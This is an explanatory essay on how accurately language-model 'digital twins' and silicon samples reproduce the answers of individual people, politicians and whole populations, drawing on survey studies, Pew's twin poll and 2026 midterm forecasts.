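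An AI playing an opponent sometimes agrees from the start. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes a debate over a draft constitution among AI characters, including a hostile figure called the Hegemon. In two of six model families, the Hegemon agreed with everyone from the first round.

Most of these characters were invented, so the studies don't show how far a simulated prime minister would drift. In the European Parliament study, Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches about each proposal with versions that argued the opposite, and simulated members at the political extremes changed their votes much more than those in the centre. Differences in speech length may explain some of this, but the result suggests that a real name and party don't fully prevent a simulated politician from being persuaded to change position.

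### Why a convincing answer can be wrong

Most readers can check an imitation of a public figure only against the person's party, job and manner, and a one-paragraph biography is enough to give the model the party and job. If an MP has promised local employers an exemption for small firms and the imitation leaves it out, a user who hasn't heard of the promise won't notice.

Simulated members of the European Parliament were also least reliable when the real ones abstained, broke with their group or belonged to the political extremes. An opponent could have guessed most of the other votes from the party. A user would learn much more from a correct warning that a member will depart from his party's position than from a prediction that he will repeat it.

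How much this matters depends on what she wants to do with the answer. For a rehearsal, an imitation that raises objections the MP never makes is still good practice, as long as his supporters would recognise them. Quoting it as his opinion is riskier. Herbold et al. and Kreutner et al. both warn that such imitations could spread false statements about politicians. If she needs a prediction, she can first ask the model about several votes he cast after its training ended, including some where he broke with his party, and check its answers against the record. A private person has no such record, so testing a simulation of one requires collecting that person's answers first.

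## Predicting one private person's answers

A developer can simulate a private person such as Ann, the Toronto nurse, by building a digital twin, a simulated version of one real person based on their interviews, survey answers or messages. Twins are already a business, and *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) mentions one startup, Simile, that recently raised 100 million dollars.

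Building a twin usually requires no new training. The developer puts the person's material into the prompt, tells an ordinary language model to answer as that person, and adds the new question. Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters in all. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that draws on ten years of a person's messages, with an added step that searches the archive for relevant ones. Material like this could overcome the limit set by a short description, but only if it is relevant to the question.

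Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. These are probably the best-known twins. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, starting with "tell me the story of your life" and going on to family, work, health, money, politics and religion. It followed a script other researchers had written for a different project and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, completed a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

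### What the 85% figure means

The first version of the paper became known for its 85% figure. That figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency over the two weeks, not the share of answers the twins got right. Park and colleagues made this adjustment because people don't always answer a survey the same way twice.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, cite different figures for the same project, taken from the paper's current version. The twins matched 72.8% of people's survey answers, and the people matched 79.5% of their own when they answered again. These are plain percentages, and dividing the first by the second gives about 92%.

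The two figures also come from different kinds of twins. The 85% was for GPT-4o twins that had only the interview, while the 72.8% was for Claude Opus 5.5 twins that also had the person's other survey answers. With the interview alone, Claude Opus 5.5 matches 69.4% of answers, or 88% of the participants' consistency. In the current version, GPT-4o with the interview matches 65.6%, or 83% of their consistency, which is close to the original 85%.

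A ratio of 85% is less impressive than it sounds because a program that ignores differences between people also scores well. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question matches 59.3% of answers, which is 75% of the participants' own consistency. No program that gives everyone the same answers can score higher, so any improvement has to come from telling people apart. The fullest twins score 13.5 points higher, which covers about two-thirds of the gap between this baseline and the participants' own consistency.

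An AI twin can predict a person's answers more accurately than her own earlier answers do. Someone who says yes to a question four times in five will agree with her own earlier answer 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), but a twin that always answers yes for her will be right 80% of the time.

Critics had worried that the interviews might contain the survey answers. Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company, Simile, though the study's design, data collection and first analyses came before it.

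### An answer in three parts

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) provides the clearest method for separating a twin's information about people in general from its information about one person. The method starts with the item mean, the average human answer to a question. Each person's answer differs from that mean. Part of the difference is stable and would appear again if the researchers repeated the question. The rest is noise from causes such as a passing mood or a slip of the finger.

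Suppose that Ann, Beth and a third nurse, Cara, rate their support for two policies from 0 to 100:

| | Answer | Item mean | Stable departure | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raise the minimum wage** | | | | |
| Ann | 95 | 70 | +20 | +5 |
| Beth | 50 | 70 | −20 | 0 |
| Cara | 65 | 70 | 0 | −5 |
| **Charge drivers to enter the city centre** | | | | |
| Ann | 25 | 40 | −10 | −5 |
| Beth | 65 | 40 | +20 | +5 |
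| Cara | 30 | 40 | −10 | 0 |

A researcher who asks Ann only once about wages sees that her answer is 25 points above the mean, but can't tell how much of that difference will last. Asking many people more than once lets the researcher estimate how much of the variation in their answers is stable overall.

The stable part can itself be split in two. Ann's stable departures average +5, so she is slightly more favourable than other people overall. Ahn and colleagues call this the person signal. They call the remainder, +15 on wages and −15 on the charge, the person-by-item signal because it is specific to each question. Beth's stable departures average zero, so they are entirely question-specific.

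Now take a program that has no information about the three women and answers 70 and 40 for all of them. Its average error is about 17 points, which we could report as an accuracy of 83 out of 100. Its answers also correlate with the real ones at 0.63, but only because the wage rise is more popular than the charge and its answers reflect that. It has zero individual fidelity, meaning it can't predict how a person's answers differ from the average answer to each question.

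The same problem affects one of Park and colleagues' results. Twins given only demographic information predicted people's scores on five personality traits with a correlation of 0.73. But the researchers calculated this correlation across the five traits within each person, and most people have somewhat similar profiles. These twins had an average error of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample's average scores for everyone. The twins given the most information did capture differences between individuals, with an average error of 0.47. When the participants themselves answered again two weeks later, their scores differed from their original ones by an average of 0.30.

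Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean from both the real answers and the predictions, correlate the remainders, and square the result. This gives the share of the variance in people's departures from the mean that the predictions explain. The measure can overstate accuracy, because a twin that predicts every departure in the right direction but at half its size still gets a perfect score.

### How much of the person the twins capture

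Peng and colleagues ran the largest test of twins on new questions. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had answered the 500 questions, and invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. These produced 164 outcomes, on subjects that ranged from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. The researchers compared each person's answers with the twin's, and also tried models that knew less:

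| What the model knew | Accuracy (1 = perfect) | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model 500 of a person's answers on top of 14 demographic facts barely improved its accuracy. The correlation in the last column compares people on one question at a time, so knowing which questions are popular doesn't raise it. (The model given no information about the person scores above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.) The full record did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still low.

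The two measures can give different results because twins can rank people correctly and still get each person's answer wrong. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. The full twins predict 3 and 5, which is no closer on average but puts the two people in the right order. That could be enough if the user only wants to know which of her colleagues is more likely to support a proposal.

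Ahn and colleagues reanalysed this study along with three other datasets. The first was Twin-2K-500 itself, and the second contained GPT-3's predictions of four political attitudes from the American National Election Studies. The third, SocSci210, collects 210 social science experiments. They tested a specially trained model on 40 of these that were left out of its training.

| Dataset | Variance in departures explained | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy |
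|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Election studies | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

In all four, the researchers would have done better to ignore the twins and predict the average answer for everybody. The first column agrees with Peng and colleagues' low correlation of 0.21, whose square is 4.4%.

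The comparison of accuracy is a little unfair to the twins. The item mean comes from other participants' answers to the same question, which the model wasn't given and which are available only after a survey has been run. A company that wants a rough idea before asking anybody can't use the item mean instead. But the comparison does show that high accuracy is no evidence that a twin captures anything specific to its person. On Twin-2K-500, the model reached 89% of people's own consistency, higher than the famous 85%, but the item mean reached 93%.

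Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found something similar in Europe. They described each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents to a model by attributes such as country and personal values, then compared the model's answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondent's own. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer of people who shared the respondent's profile, but at only 0.28 with the respondent's own answers. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26.

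Some of that gap is unavoidable, because real people's answers correlated at only 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile. Even a model that used the profile perfectly could reach a correlation of only about 0.44, and the models fell well short of that. They also exaggerated how much a profile reveals. Profiles accounted for 19% of the variance in people's answers, but the variance they produced in Gemini's answers equaled 62% of the total variance in people's answers. Someone who read a few of these simulated answers would probably conclude that a person's values determine her opinions far more than they do.

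### Is the rest just noise?

A defender of twins could reply that people are too fickle for anyone to predict how their answers vary. If most of the variation were noise, explaining 5% of it might be close to the best possible.

Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of these questions to estimate that 61.2% of the variance in departures is stable and 38.8% is noise. The twins' 5.3% is therefore about 9% of what a perfect predictor could explain, and most of the variance they miss reflects something lasting about the person.

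Nearly all of the stable part is specific to the question. Of its 61.2 percentage points, 54.8 come from this person-by-item signal and only 6.4 from a person's general tendency to answer higher or lower. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about a tenth of the question-specific part. This helps to explain why a general portrait of somebody is of limited use. If we know that Beth is warm and conscientious, we can infer something about how she answers surveys but little about her opinion of road charges.

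For comparison, people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part. The figure isn't 100% because earlier answers contain noise too. By Ahn and colleagues' estimates, an answer has about 54.8 parts of question-specific signal to 37.5 parts of passing noise, so it should recover roughly $54.8/(54.8+37.5) = 59\%$. A twin couldn't have used those earlier answers, because it would then have had nothing to predict. But the earlier answers show that the signal exists and that asking one short question captures more of it than giving a language model the answers to 500 other questions.

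### Where twins do better

The twins' predictions contain a small amount of information specific to the individual. Ahn and colleagues took the predictions for Peng and colleagues' studies and reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, repeating this 10,000 times. The variance explained fell from 4.4% to at most 0.036%. If the twins had been giving generic answers with random variation, swapping their predictions would have made no difference.

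The twins also did far better on some questions than on others. On ten questions in Twin-2K-500 about support for particular policies, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance in departures, roughly a quarter of the question-specific signal. On 29 other questions, which included psychology experiments, it recovered 0.4 points, although people's departures were almost as stable there. The twins are built from records that include each person's party and political ideology, which probably helps with policy questions. This information may not help with politics in general, because Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others.

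Ahn and colleagues did not test twins that use interviews. Their datasets contain surveys and experiments, and Park and colleagues have not released their interviews. This gap matters because those twins look better on the available evidence. The 13.5-point lead over the most common answer already shows that the twins match individuals to some degree. Park and colleagues also compared their twins with a generic simulation that had no information about anybody. The fullest twins agreed with their own person on 73% of answers and with the generic simulation on 64%. In Peng and colleagues' study, by contrast, even twins with the full record were closer to the generic model than to the people they were supposed to represent.

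One likely reason is that the survey asked about politics, religion, work and family, which participants had already discussed at length in the interview. Even after the researchers removed the overlapping questions, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions that she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Making such inferences is much of what we would want from a twin, but it depends on the interviewer having raised the right subject.

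The fullest twins did no better than simpler methods at predicting choices in the economic games, where participants decided, for instance, how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. Their predictions were off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for twins with only demographics and 0.28 for a program that gives everyone the average choice. Two hours of a person's life story apparently did little to help predict how they would behave with real money at stake.

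Park and colleagues offer other academics access to the participants' survey answers and the twins' predictions, so somebody could now apply the item-mean test to the interview twins. Until then, Ahn and colleagues' results shouldn't be treated as a final judgment of those twins, nor the 72.8% as a measure of how well twins predict answers on subjects the interview didn't cover.

### More detail, newer models and more training

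Giving a twin more information about its person improves its predictions somewhat. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis of the Peng studies, the variance explained rose from 0.1% with no personal information to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record of 500 answers, which still left most of the variance unexplained.

The content of the extra material seems to matter more than its length. Park and colleagues found that a short paragraph of self-description from each participant did no better than demographics. Removing a random 80% of the interview lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points, so the first half-hour or so of material improved accuracy much more than the rest. Reducing the interviews to bullet points, which keep the facts but lose the person's way of speaking, lowered accuracy by less than a point. Peng and colleagues similarly found that a summary a tenth as long worked about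 as well as the full record.

When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced GPT-4o, the accuracy of Park and colleagues' fullest twins rose from 68.3% to 72.8%, and the accuracy of twins with only demographics rose almost as much, from 56.2% to 60.4%. The fullest twins were about 12 points more accurate with either model. The newer model seems better at guessing what people typically say, but not much better at using what a particular person has told it. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none beat GPT-4.1 at its best setting, which reached a correlation of 0.23.

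The records contain more information than the twins extract. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method far simpler than a language model, to the same records. It explained 9.0% of the variance in departures in the Peng studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the twins. But the regression had a big advantage because it was trained on other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Unlike a language model, it can't predict answers to a question that nobody has answered yet.

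Developers can also train the model further on human answers, with mixed results. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and survey answers. Its accuracy on new people rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best of any method they tried. But Ahn and colleagues found that two models recovered less of the question-specific signal after training than before. In the Peng studies, the trained model's answers varied almost as much as people's, but the model gave more of them to the wrong people, and recovery fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7.

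A likely explanation is that Park and colleagues trained their model on other people's answers to the survey questions used in the test, whereas Peng and colleagues trained theirs on one set of questions and tested it on another. Results from SocSci210 fit this explanation. A model trained on 170 of its studies explained 7.6% of the variance in departures in those studies, but only 0.7% in the 40 it wasn't trained on. An ordinary GPT-4o-mini explained 1.8% in those 40. The explanation may not cover the trained model from Twin-2K-500, whose developers didn't report which participants they trained it on. Even so, a buyer should ask a seller of trained twins whether the test questions were new to the model.

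Familiar questions can also make a twin look more accurate than it is. In the Peng studies, the twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic published experiment but none in a newly designed one. They had probably learned the published result from their training text. They also tended to answer factual questions perfectly where the people they simulated made mistakes, so a twin of Cara would correctly answer some questions that Cara would get wrong.

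Accuracy varied somewhat between groups of people. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found a 6.9-point accuracy gap between education groups when the twins were based only on demographics, and a 2.7-point gap when they were based on the interviews and surveys. The participants' own consistency differed by 3.5 points between these groups, so a gap of that size isn't necessarily a sign of unfairness in the twins.

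### Twins made from messages and conversations

Few people will sit through a two-hour interview, but many have years of messages on their phones. An AI twin that draws on those messages can learn how a person writes, which raises the question of whether it also learns what they think.

Wellyanto and colleagues tested the twin's writing with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges text messages with two hidden players and tries to identify one of them. In their Personal Imitation Game, the judge knows the person being imitated. The twin used messages from one of the paper's authors, and 20 of that author's friends and colleagues took part. They discussed an invented problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, for up to ten minutes. The rules banned questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" because the answers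 would have immediately revealed who was who.

When the twin played against the author, the judges picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When it played against a friend who was imitating the author, they picked the twin in 7 of 10. Neither result is distinguishable from guessing ($p$ = 0.26 and 0.34). To reach the usual significance threshold, the judges needed to pick the author in at least 15 of 20 rounds, or the twin in at least 9 of 10.

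Twenty rounds are too few to show that the twin was indistinguishable from the author, since a result of 13 is compatible with friends recognising the author anywhere from about 43% to 82% of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues accept this and present the game as their main contribution. They also describe a related test, again with a decade of one volunteer's messages, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by plausibility. Current methods failed with the acquaintances but did much better with strangers. Even a larger study of the game couldn't show whether the twin shares the author's opinions, because the conversation is about an elephant.

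The evidence so far on predicting one private person's answers is discouraging. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The models' answers weren't consistently better with the posts than with no text at all, and adding more posts didn't steadily reduce the error. The models often stayed near the middle of the scale for people with very high or very low scores, the people for whom a personal prediction would be most informative. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old, and a personality questionnaire is hard to answer from posts such as holiday photos and jokes.

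Ye and colleagues tried to separate sounding like a particular person from judging like that person. They used recorded video calls between strangers, who had rated afterwards how much they liked each other. For each of 710 people, they built a simulated twin from the person's other calls, then had pairs of twins meet and rate each other. Liking in the simulated conversations correlated with liking between the real pairs at 0.28. When the same model read the real conversations instead, the correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.32.

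The twins were much worse at distinguishing their owner's view from the other person's. They correctly identified which of the two people had liked the other more in 53% to 54% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. A simple comparison of how generously each person had rated earlier partners was right in 56% of pairs.

Training the twins to speak more like their owners didn't improve predictions in the planned test and made them worse in a later exploratory one. The training also damaged the conversations, so these results don't quite prove that voice is irrelevant. These twins repeated whole sentences in about 70% of calls, compared with 6% for the ordinary twins and none for the real people. A better method might copy the voice without this damage, but the twin would still have to learn separately how its owner makes decisions. The most promising step toward this used people's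 past ratings. Ye and colleagues trained a small statistical model on other real calls to combine a twin's impressions with its owner's rating history, and this predicted the owner's ratings better than the history alone.

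## Reproducing the spread of opinion in a population

A pollster needs to know how many people hold each view, not what each person thinks. A thousand digital twins that are often wrong about their owners could still give accurate totals if their errors cancelled out. Low individual fidelity therefore doesn't rule out high distributional fidelity, which is how well the spread of simulated answers to a question matches the spread of human answers.

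In a 2023 article called *Out of One, Many*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the silicon sample, a set of simulated respondents used in place of surveyed people. They wrote descriptions of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies between 2012 and 2020, and asked a language model how each had voted. The model matched people's actual choices about 90% of the time, according to a review of this early work in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

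That result started a field, but a vote is one of the easiest answers for a model to predict when it is given the person's party. The predicted total can also be far off even when 90% of the individual votes match. Suppose 52 of every 100 voters chose candidate A. A simulation that gets 90 of those votes right could put A anywhere from 42 to 62, depending on which candidate the ten mistakes favor.

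These methods soon drew criticism. According to Verasight, Santurkar and colleagues found that such methods worked much better for majority groups, especially White people, than for others. James Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that simulated answers varied far less than real respondents' answers, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months. The test also had a problem, because the elections were already over and the model's training data could have included coverage of them.

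### A poll of twins

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center report, describes a much harder test. The researchers built an AI twin for each of several thousand members of Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing panel of randomly selected US adults. The prompt gave the member's demographic details, including party, ideology and recent votes, along with 71 answers from a 2025 survey of political attitudes. GPT-5.1 added an "expert reflection" on each person, a list of inferences from the profile written in the voice of a social scientist. The twin then took a survey one question at a time, in the same order as its human counterpart, and the system added each answer to the prompt before asking the next.

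The researchers repeated three surveys from 2026 in this way, using twins of 6,700 people for January, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April. Claude Opus 4.6 played the twins in all three, and GPT-5.1 also played them in January.

The researchers knew from earlier work that models are generally more accurate when asked directly for the percentages in a whole population than when used this way. But those percentages may be inconsistent from one group to the next, and they can't show which kinds of people a model gets wrong. The results are therefore a fair test of twins, but they somewhat understate what language models know about public opinion.

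Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' percentages were off by about 12 points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. A question about sleep, from Pew Research Center's chapter on variety, gives an idea of what an error of roughly this size looks like:

| Hours of sleep a night | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 5% | 0% |
| 5 to 6 | 39% | 69% |
| 7 to 9 | 54% | 31% |
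| 10 or more | 2% | 0% |

The gaps are 5, 30, 23 and 2 points, which average 15. Half their sum is 30, so 30 of every 100 twins would have to change their answer before the two columns matched. Statisticians call this half-sum the total variation distance. If $p_k$ is the share of people who choose option $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of twins, then

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

The measure is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when people and twins never choose the same option. On a question with four options, an average gap of 12 percentage points per option means that about a quarter of the twins would have to change their answers to match the distribution of people's answers.

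Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports an average error of 12.4 points overall, but 15.1 for Black adults and 16.1 for Republicans. Human results are noisier for small groups, which could add a little to the measured error. That probably doesn't explain the figure for Republicans, who are not a small group.

Events explain part of the Republican figure. President Trump's approval among Americans was 37% in January 2026 and 34% in April. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval among the twins was 46% both times. For Democrats and people who lean Democratic, the twins were never more than three points off. For Republicans and people who lean Republican, the twins' figure was 88% in both months, while the real figure fell from 72% to 69%. Real national approval was last as high as the twins'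 in February 2025, so on this question the twins resembled the country a year earlier. We would expect this from a model whose training ended before much of the decline, playing people whose attitudes came from a 2025 survey.

Old information can't explain the answers about trade with China, though. When asked whether the United States or China benefits more, 98% of the twins chose China, compared with 42% of people. Of the people surveyed, 24% said the two countries benefit equally, 10% said the United States, and 19% weren't sure. On a question about Iran's influence in the world, 92% of the twins answered that it had stayed the same, compared with 33% of people.

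On 47% of the questions, no twin chose at least one of the answer options, which never happened among the people. At least one option was chosen by fewer than 1% of respondents on 66% of the questions for the twins and 1% for the people. Some of the missing groups are quite large. Thirteen percent of Americans have visited ten or more foreign countries, but only 1% of the twins had. No twin answered that "honest" or "mentally sharp" describes Trump very well, although between a tenth and a quarter of Americans say this of each phrase.

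In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical post, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) asks which of the two samples is right, since a survey panel may also misrepresent the public. That is a reasonable worry about polling in general, but it doesn't explain why the twins differed from the panel. The researchers built the twins from the panel's own respondents, so the twins should have matched the panel even if it represented Americans poorly.

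### Two models, two publics

The January survey allows a direct comparison of models, because GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 played the same people. Pew Research Center reports average errors of 13.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Opus. The totals are close, but the two sets of answers describe very different countries:

| | People | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going | 69% | 70% | 100% |
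| Say most big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Want abortion legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |
| Republicans who say their party's members of Congress must support Trump's policies | 38% | 19% | 73% |

A campaign that relied on GPT-5.1 would conclude that almost all of Trump's voters are devoted to him, while one that used Opus would conclude that half of them have reservations. The models also produced opposite results for Republicans' views of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Among real Republicans, 74% viewed him favourably. Opus put the figure at 85%, while GPT-5.1 estimated that 63% viewed him unfavourably.

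When the models disagreed, GPT-5.1 tended to pick the ends of a scale, such as "extremely" or "not at all", while Opus tended to pick middle options such as "somewhat". Both models simulated nearly every American as worried about the price of petrol, when 68% are, but GPT-5.1 mostly answered "very concerned" and Opus "somewhat concerned". Because both models worked from the same profiles, such differences come from the models rather than the respondents' records.

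GPT-5.1 and Opus each came within five points on some questions, but the two sets of questions barely overlap (Pew Research Center, *Appendix B*, 2026). A user can't tell in advance which questions either model will get nearly right. Nor can a user choose GPT-5.1 for one subject and Opus for another, because Pew found no topic on which one model was consistently stronger.

### If every twin gives its likeliest answer

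Much of this near-unanimity could arise because each twin gives its most likely answer, even if the model represents public opinion well. Suppose the model's estimate of the national split on trade with China is exactly right, but it can't predict how individual twins differ. It would then give every twin a 42% probability of answering "China", 24% "equally", 19% "not sure" and 10% "the United States". Drawing each twin's answer at random from these probabilities would reproduce the national split, but always choosing the most likely answer would make 100% of the twins answer "China", close to the observed 98%.

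Profiles do distinguish people to some extent, and this softens the effect. Take a yes-or-no question that 60% of people answer with yes, and let $p_i$ be the probability of yes for twin $i$. The $p_i$ average 0.6, but the share of twins that say yes is now the share whose $p_i$ is above one half. If the $p_i$ roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, that share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.6 - 0.5}{\sigma}\right)$$

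where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its centre. With $\sigma$ at 0.2, 69% of the twins say yes. With $\sigma$ at 0.1 it is 84%, and at 0.05 it is 98%. The less a profile reveals about the answer, the more a modest lean turns into a consensus. Party reveals a great deal about approval of Trump, and there the twins were divided. It probably reveals much less about Iran's influence.

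Twins that give their likeliest answers could also exaggerate differences between groups. If 55% of one group and 45% of another would say yes, the share of twins saying yes could be near 100% for the first group and near 0% for the second. Smith found that the twins did tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

But it can't be the whole explanation. Choosing the likeliest answer should normally make the most common human answer even more common among the twins, but on sleep they overused the second most common one. Similarly, 77% of twins thought Canada was getting weaker, compared with 23% of people. On questions like these, the model's probabilities were probably wrong before any twin chose an answer. The mechanism also doesn't explain why GPT-5.1's likeliest answers are at the ends of the scale and Opus's are in the middle.

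A model's sampled answers may vary little because the temperature was low, or because post-training left one option with nearly all the probability at any ordinary temperature, as with text-davinci-003.

To separate these possibilities, a researcher could put the trade question to each twin fifty times at a temperature of 1, starting each time from the same profile and earlier answers, and average the results over all the twins. An average near 42% for China would mean that the model had the right spread and that choosing a single answer had hidden it. If the average stayed near 98%, the model itself would be overconfident, and more sampling would not fix it. Some other wrong figure would point to errors in how the model represents the public.

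### The 2026 midterm elections

A model can't have memorized the result of an election that hasn't happened yet. For the US midterms of November 2026, Verasight simulated voters in 14 competitive Senate races and finalized its forecasts five weeks before election day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it stands to gain commercially if simulated ones fail, but it documents its method publicly and could not control the outcome.

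The company drew 1,000 invented voters per state from a detailed statistical model of the population, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and current party loyalties. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, gave each voter a probability of supporting each candidate. The root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses, was 8.3 points for the forecasts of the margin between the two parties and 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. The simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners, and the polls correctly predicted 10.

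The simulation was less accurate than the polls, but not by a wide margin. Both methods leaned too far towards the Republicans, by 5.7 points on average for the simulation and 3.8 for the polls. Removing each method's average lean would reduce the errors to about 6.0 points ($\sqrt{8.3^2 - 5.7^2}$) for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. The comparison covers only fourteen races, and the election returns were still preliminary. The simulation also had a large advantage, because its model of each state already included the 2024 result. Comparing it with a forecast that simply repeated that result would help show how much GPT-6-sol contributed.

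The results for groups give some support to the likeliest-answer explanation. Verasight added up probabilities instead of taking one answer from each simulated voter. Its simulated groups usually differed in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79 with a large poll of real voters, but the differences were too small. In the Pew test, where each twin gave a single answer, the differences between groups tended to be too big. The explanation predicts this contrast, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two projects also used different models, profiles and questions.

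A second team, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), got a very different result from richer characters in *Polling Without People*. The simulated voters had biographies and memories of major events, and some also read the news before choosing a candidate for the House of Representatives. They gave the Democrats a national lead of 18.7 points when the polling average was 8.7. Adding this material to characters who had only demographics moved the estimate towards the polls and then well past them.

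Jonaitis and colleagues compared their estimate with polls rather than the election result, so the true error may differ from ten points. But one simulation leaned too far towards the Republicans and the other apparently too far towards the Democrats, so no standard correction, such as always adding a few points for one party, would have helped both.

Verasight's earlier *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that switching to GPT-5 with written-out reasoning, and adding turnout and an attitude question to the profiles, did not reliably improve accuracy. On immigration, the upgraded system was off by 11.3 points. The report also found that simulations can approximate answers to the most commonly asked poll questions, but they failed on most novel questions and for subgroups.

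### Correcting twins with human answers

The best case for silicon samples comes from methods that combine them with real data. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini, at a temperature of zero, to simulate 2,058 twins answering 489 older Pew questions with five options each. Before correction, the twins' answers had a total variation distance of 0.331 from the human ones, which means about a third of the twins' answers would have to change to match the human distribution.

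The correction assumes that a researcher knows how people answered other questions, but not the new one. It gives some twins more weight than others, and adds imaginary respondents who always choose the same option whatever the question is. The predicted spread for a new question is

$$\hat{P} = \sum_i w_i\, y_i + \pi$$

where $y_i$ is twin $i$'s answer, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\pi$ lists the shares of the imaginary respondents who always choose the first option, the second, and so on. All the weights and shares add up to one. A computer picks the values that best reproduce the known human answers, then applies them to the new question. If the twins never choose "strongly agree" but a tenth of people usually do, the imaginary respondents can make up the difference.

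Fan and colleagues left out each question in turn and predicted the answers to it from the other 488. The distance fell from 0.331 to 0.170, so roughly half as many respondents were misplaced.

The researchers also tested each half of the method alone. With new weights for the twins but no imaginary respondents, the distance was 0.276. With only the imaginary respondents, it was 0.226. This second version uses no language model and predicts the same spread of answers for every question, yet it accounts for about two-thirds of the full method's improvement over the uncorrected twins. Adding the reweighted twins lowered the distance further to 0.170, which shows that they carry information about how one question differs from another.

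The human results for these questions were public before GPT-4.1-mini's release, so its training data may have included some of them, though the poor uncorrected scores suggest that this didn't help much. The method also needs many earlier answers to similar questions, which a polling company has but a user who wants to know what small employers think of a wage bill usually doesn't.

A related version of the method predicts individuals' responses, using film ratings from 500 people. For a new film that nobody in the group has rated, a statistical program uses the twins' ratings alone to estimate how ratings of that film depend on ratings of the 249 others. It then applies that rule to the people's own ratings of those 249 films. The average correlation with people's real ratings was 0.516, compared with 0.349 for the plain twins and 0.406 for twins with the same human ratings in the prompt.

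This removes the need for other people's answers to the question being predicted, which limited the ridge regression that beat the twins in Ahn and colleagues' analysis. It also shows that a twin can be useful even if it is wrong about the person it simulates. The twins' answers only have to correlate across questions in roughly the way people's answers do. For example, if people who like one film tend to like another, the twins' answers should show the same pattern.

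Developers can also train a model directly on survey results. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) cites SubPOP, a project that trained models to predict how the answers of particular groups divide. The paper describes these models as strong on surveys like those in their training data but weaker on new ones. Fan and colleagues cite a case in which trained twins did worse than ordinary prompted ones. Training individual twins also gave mixed results, which depended largely on whether the questions were familiar.

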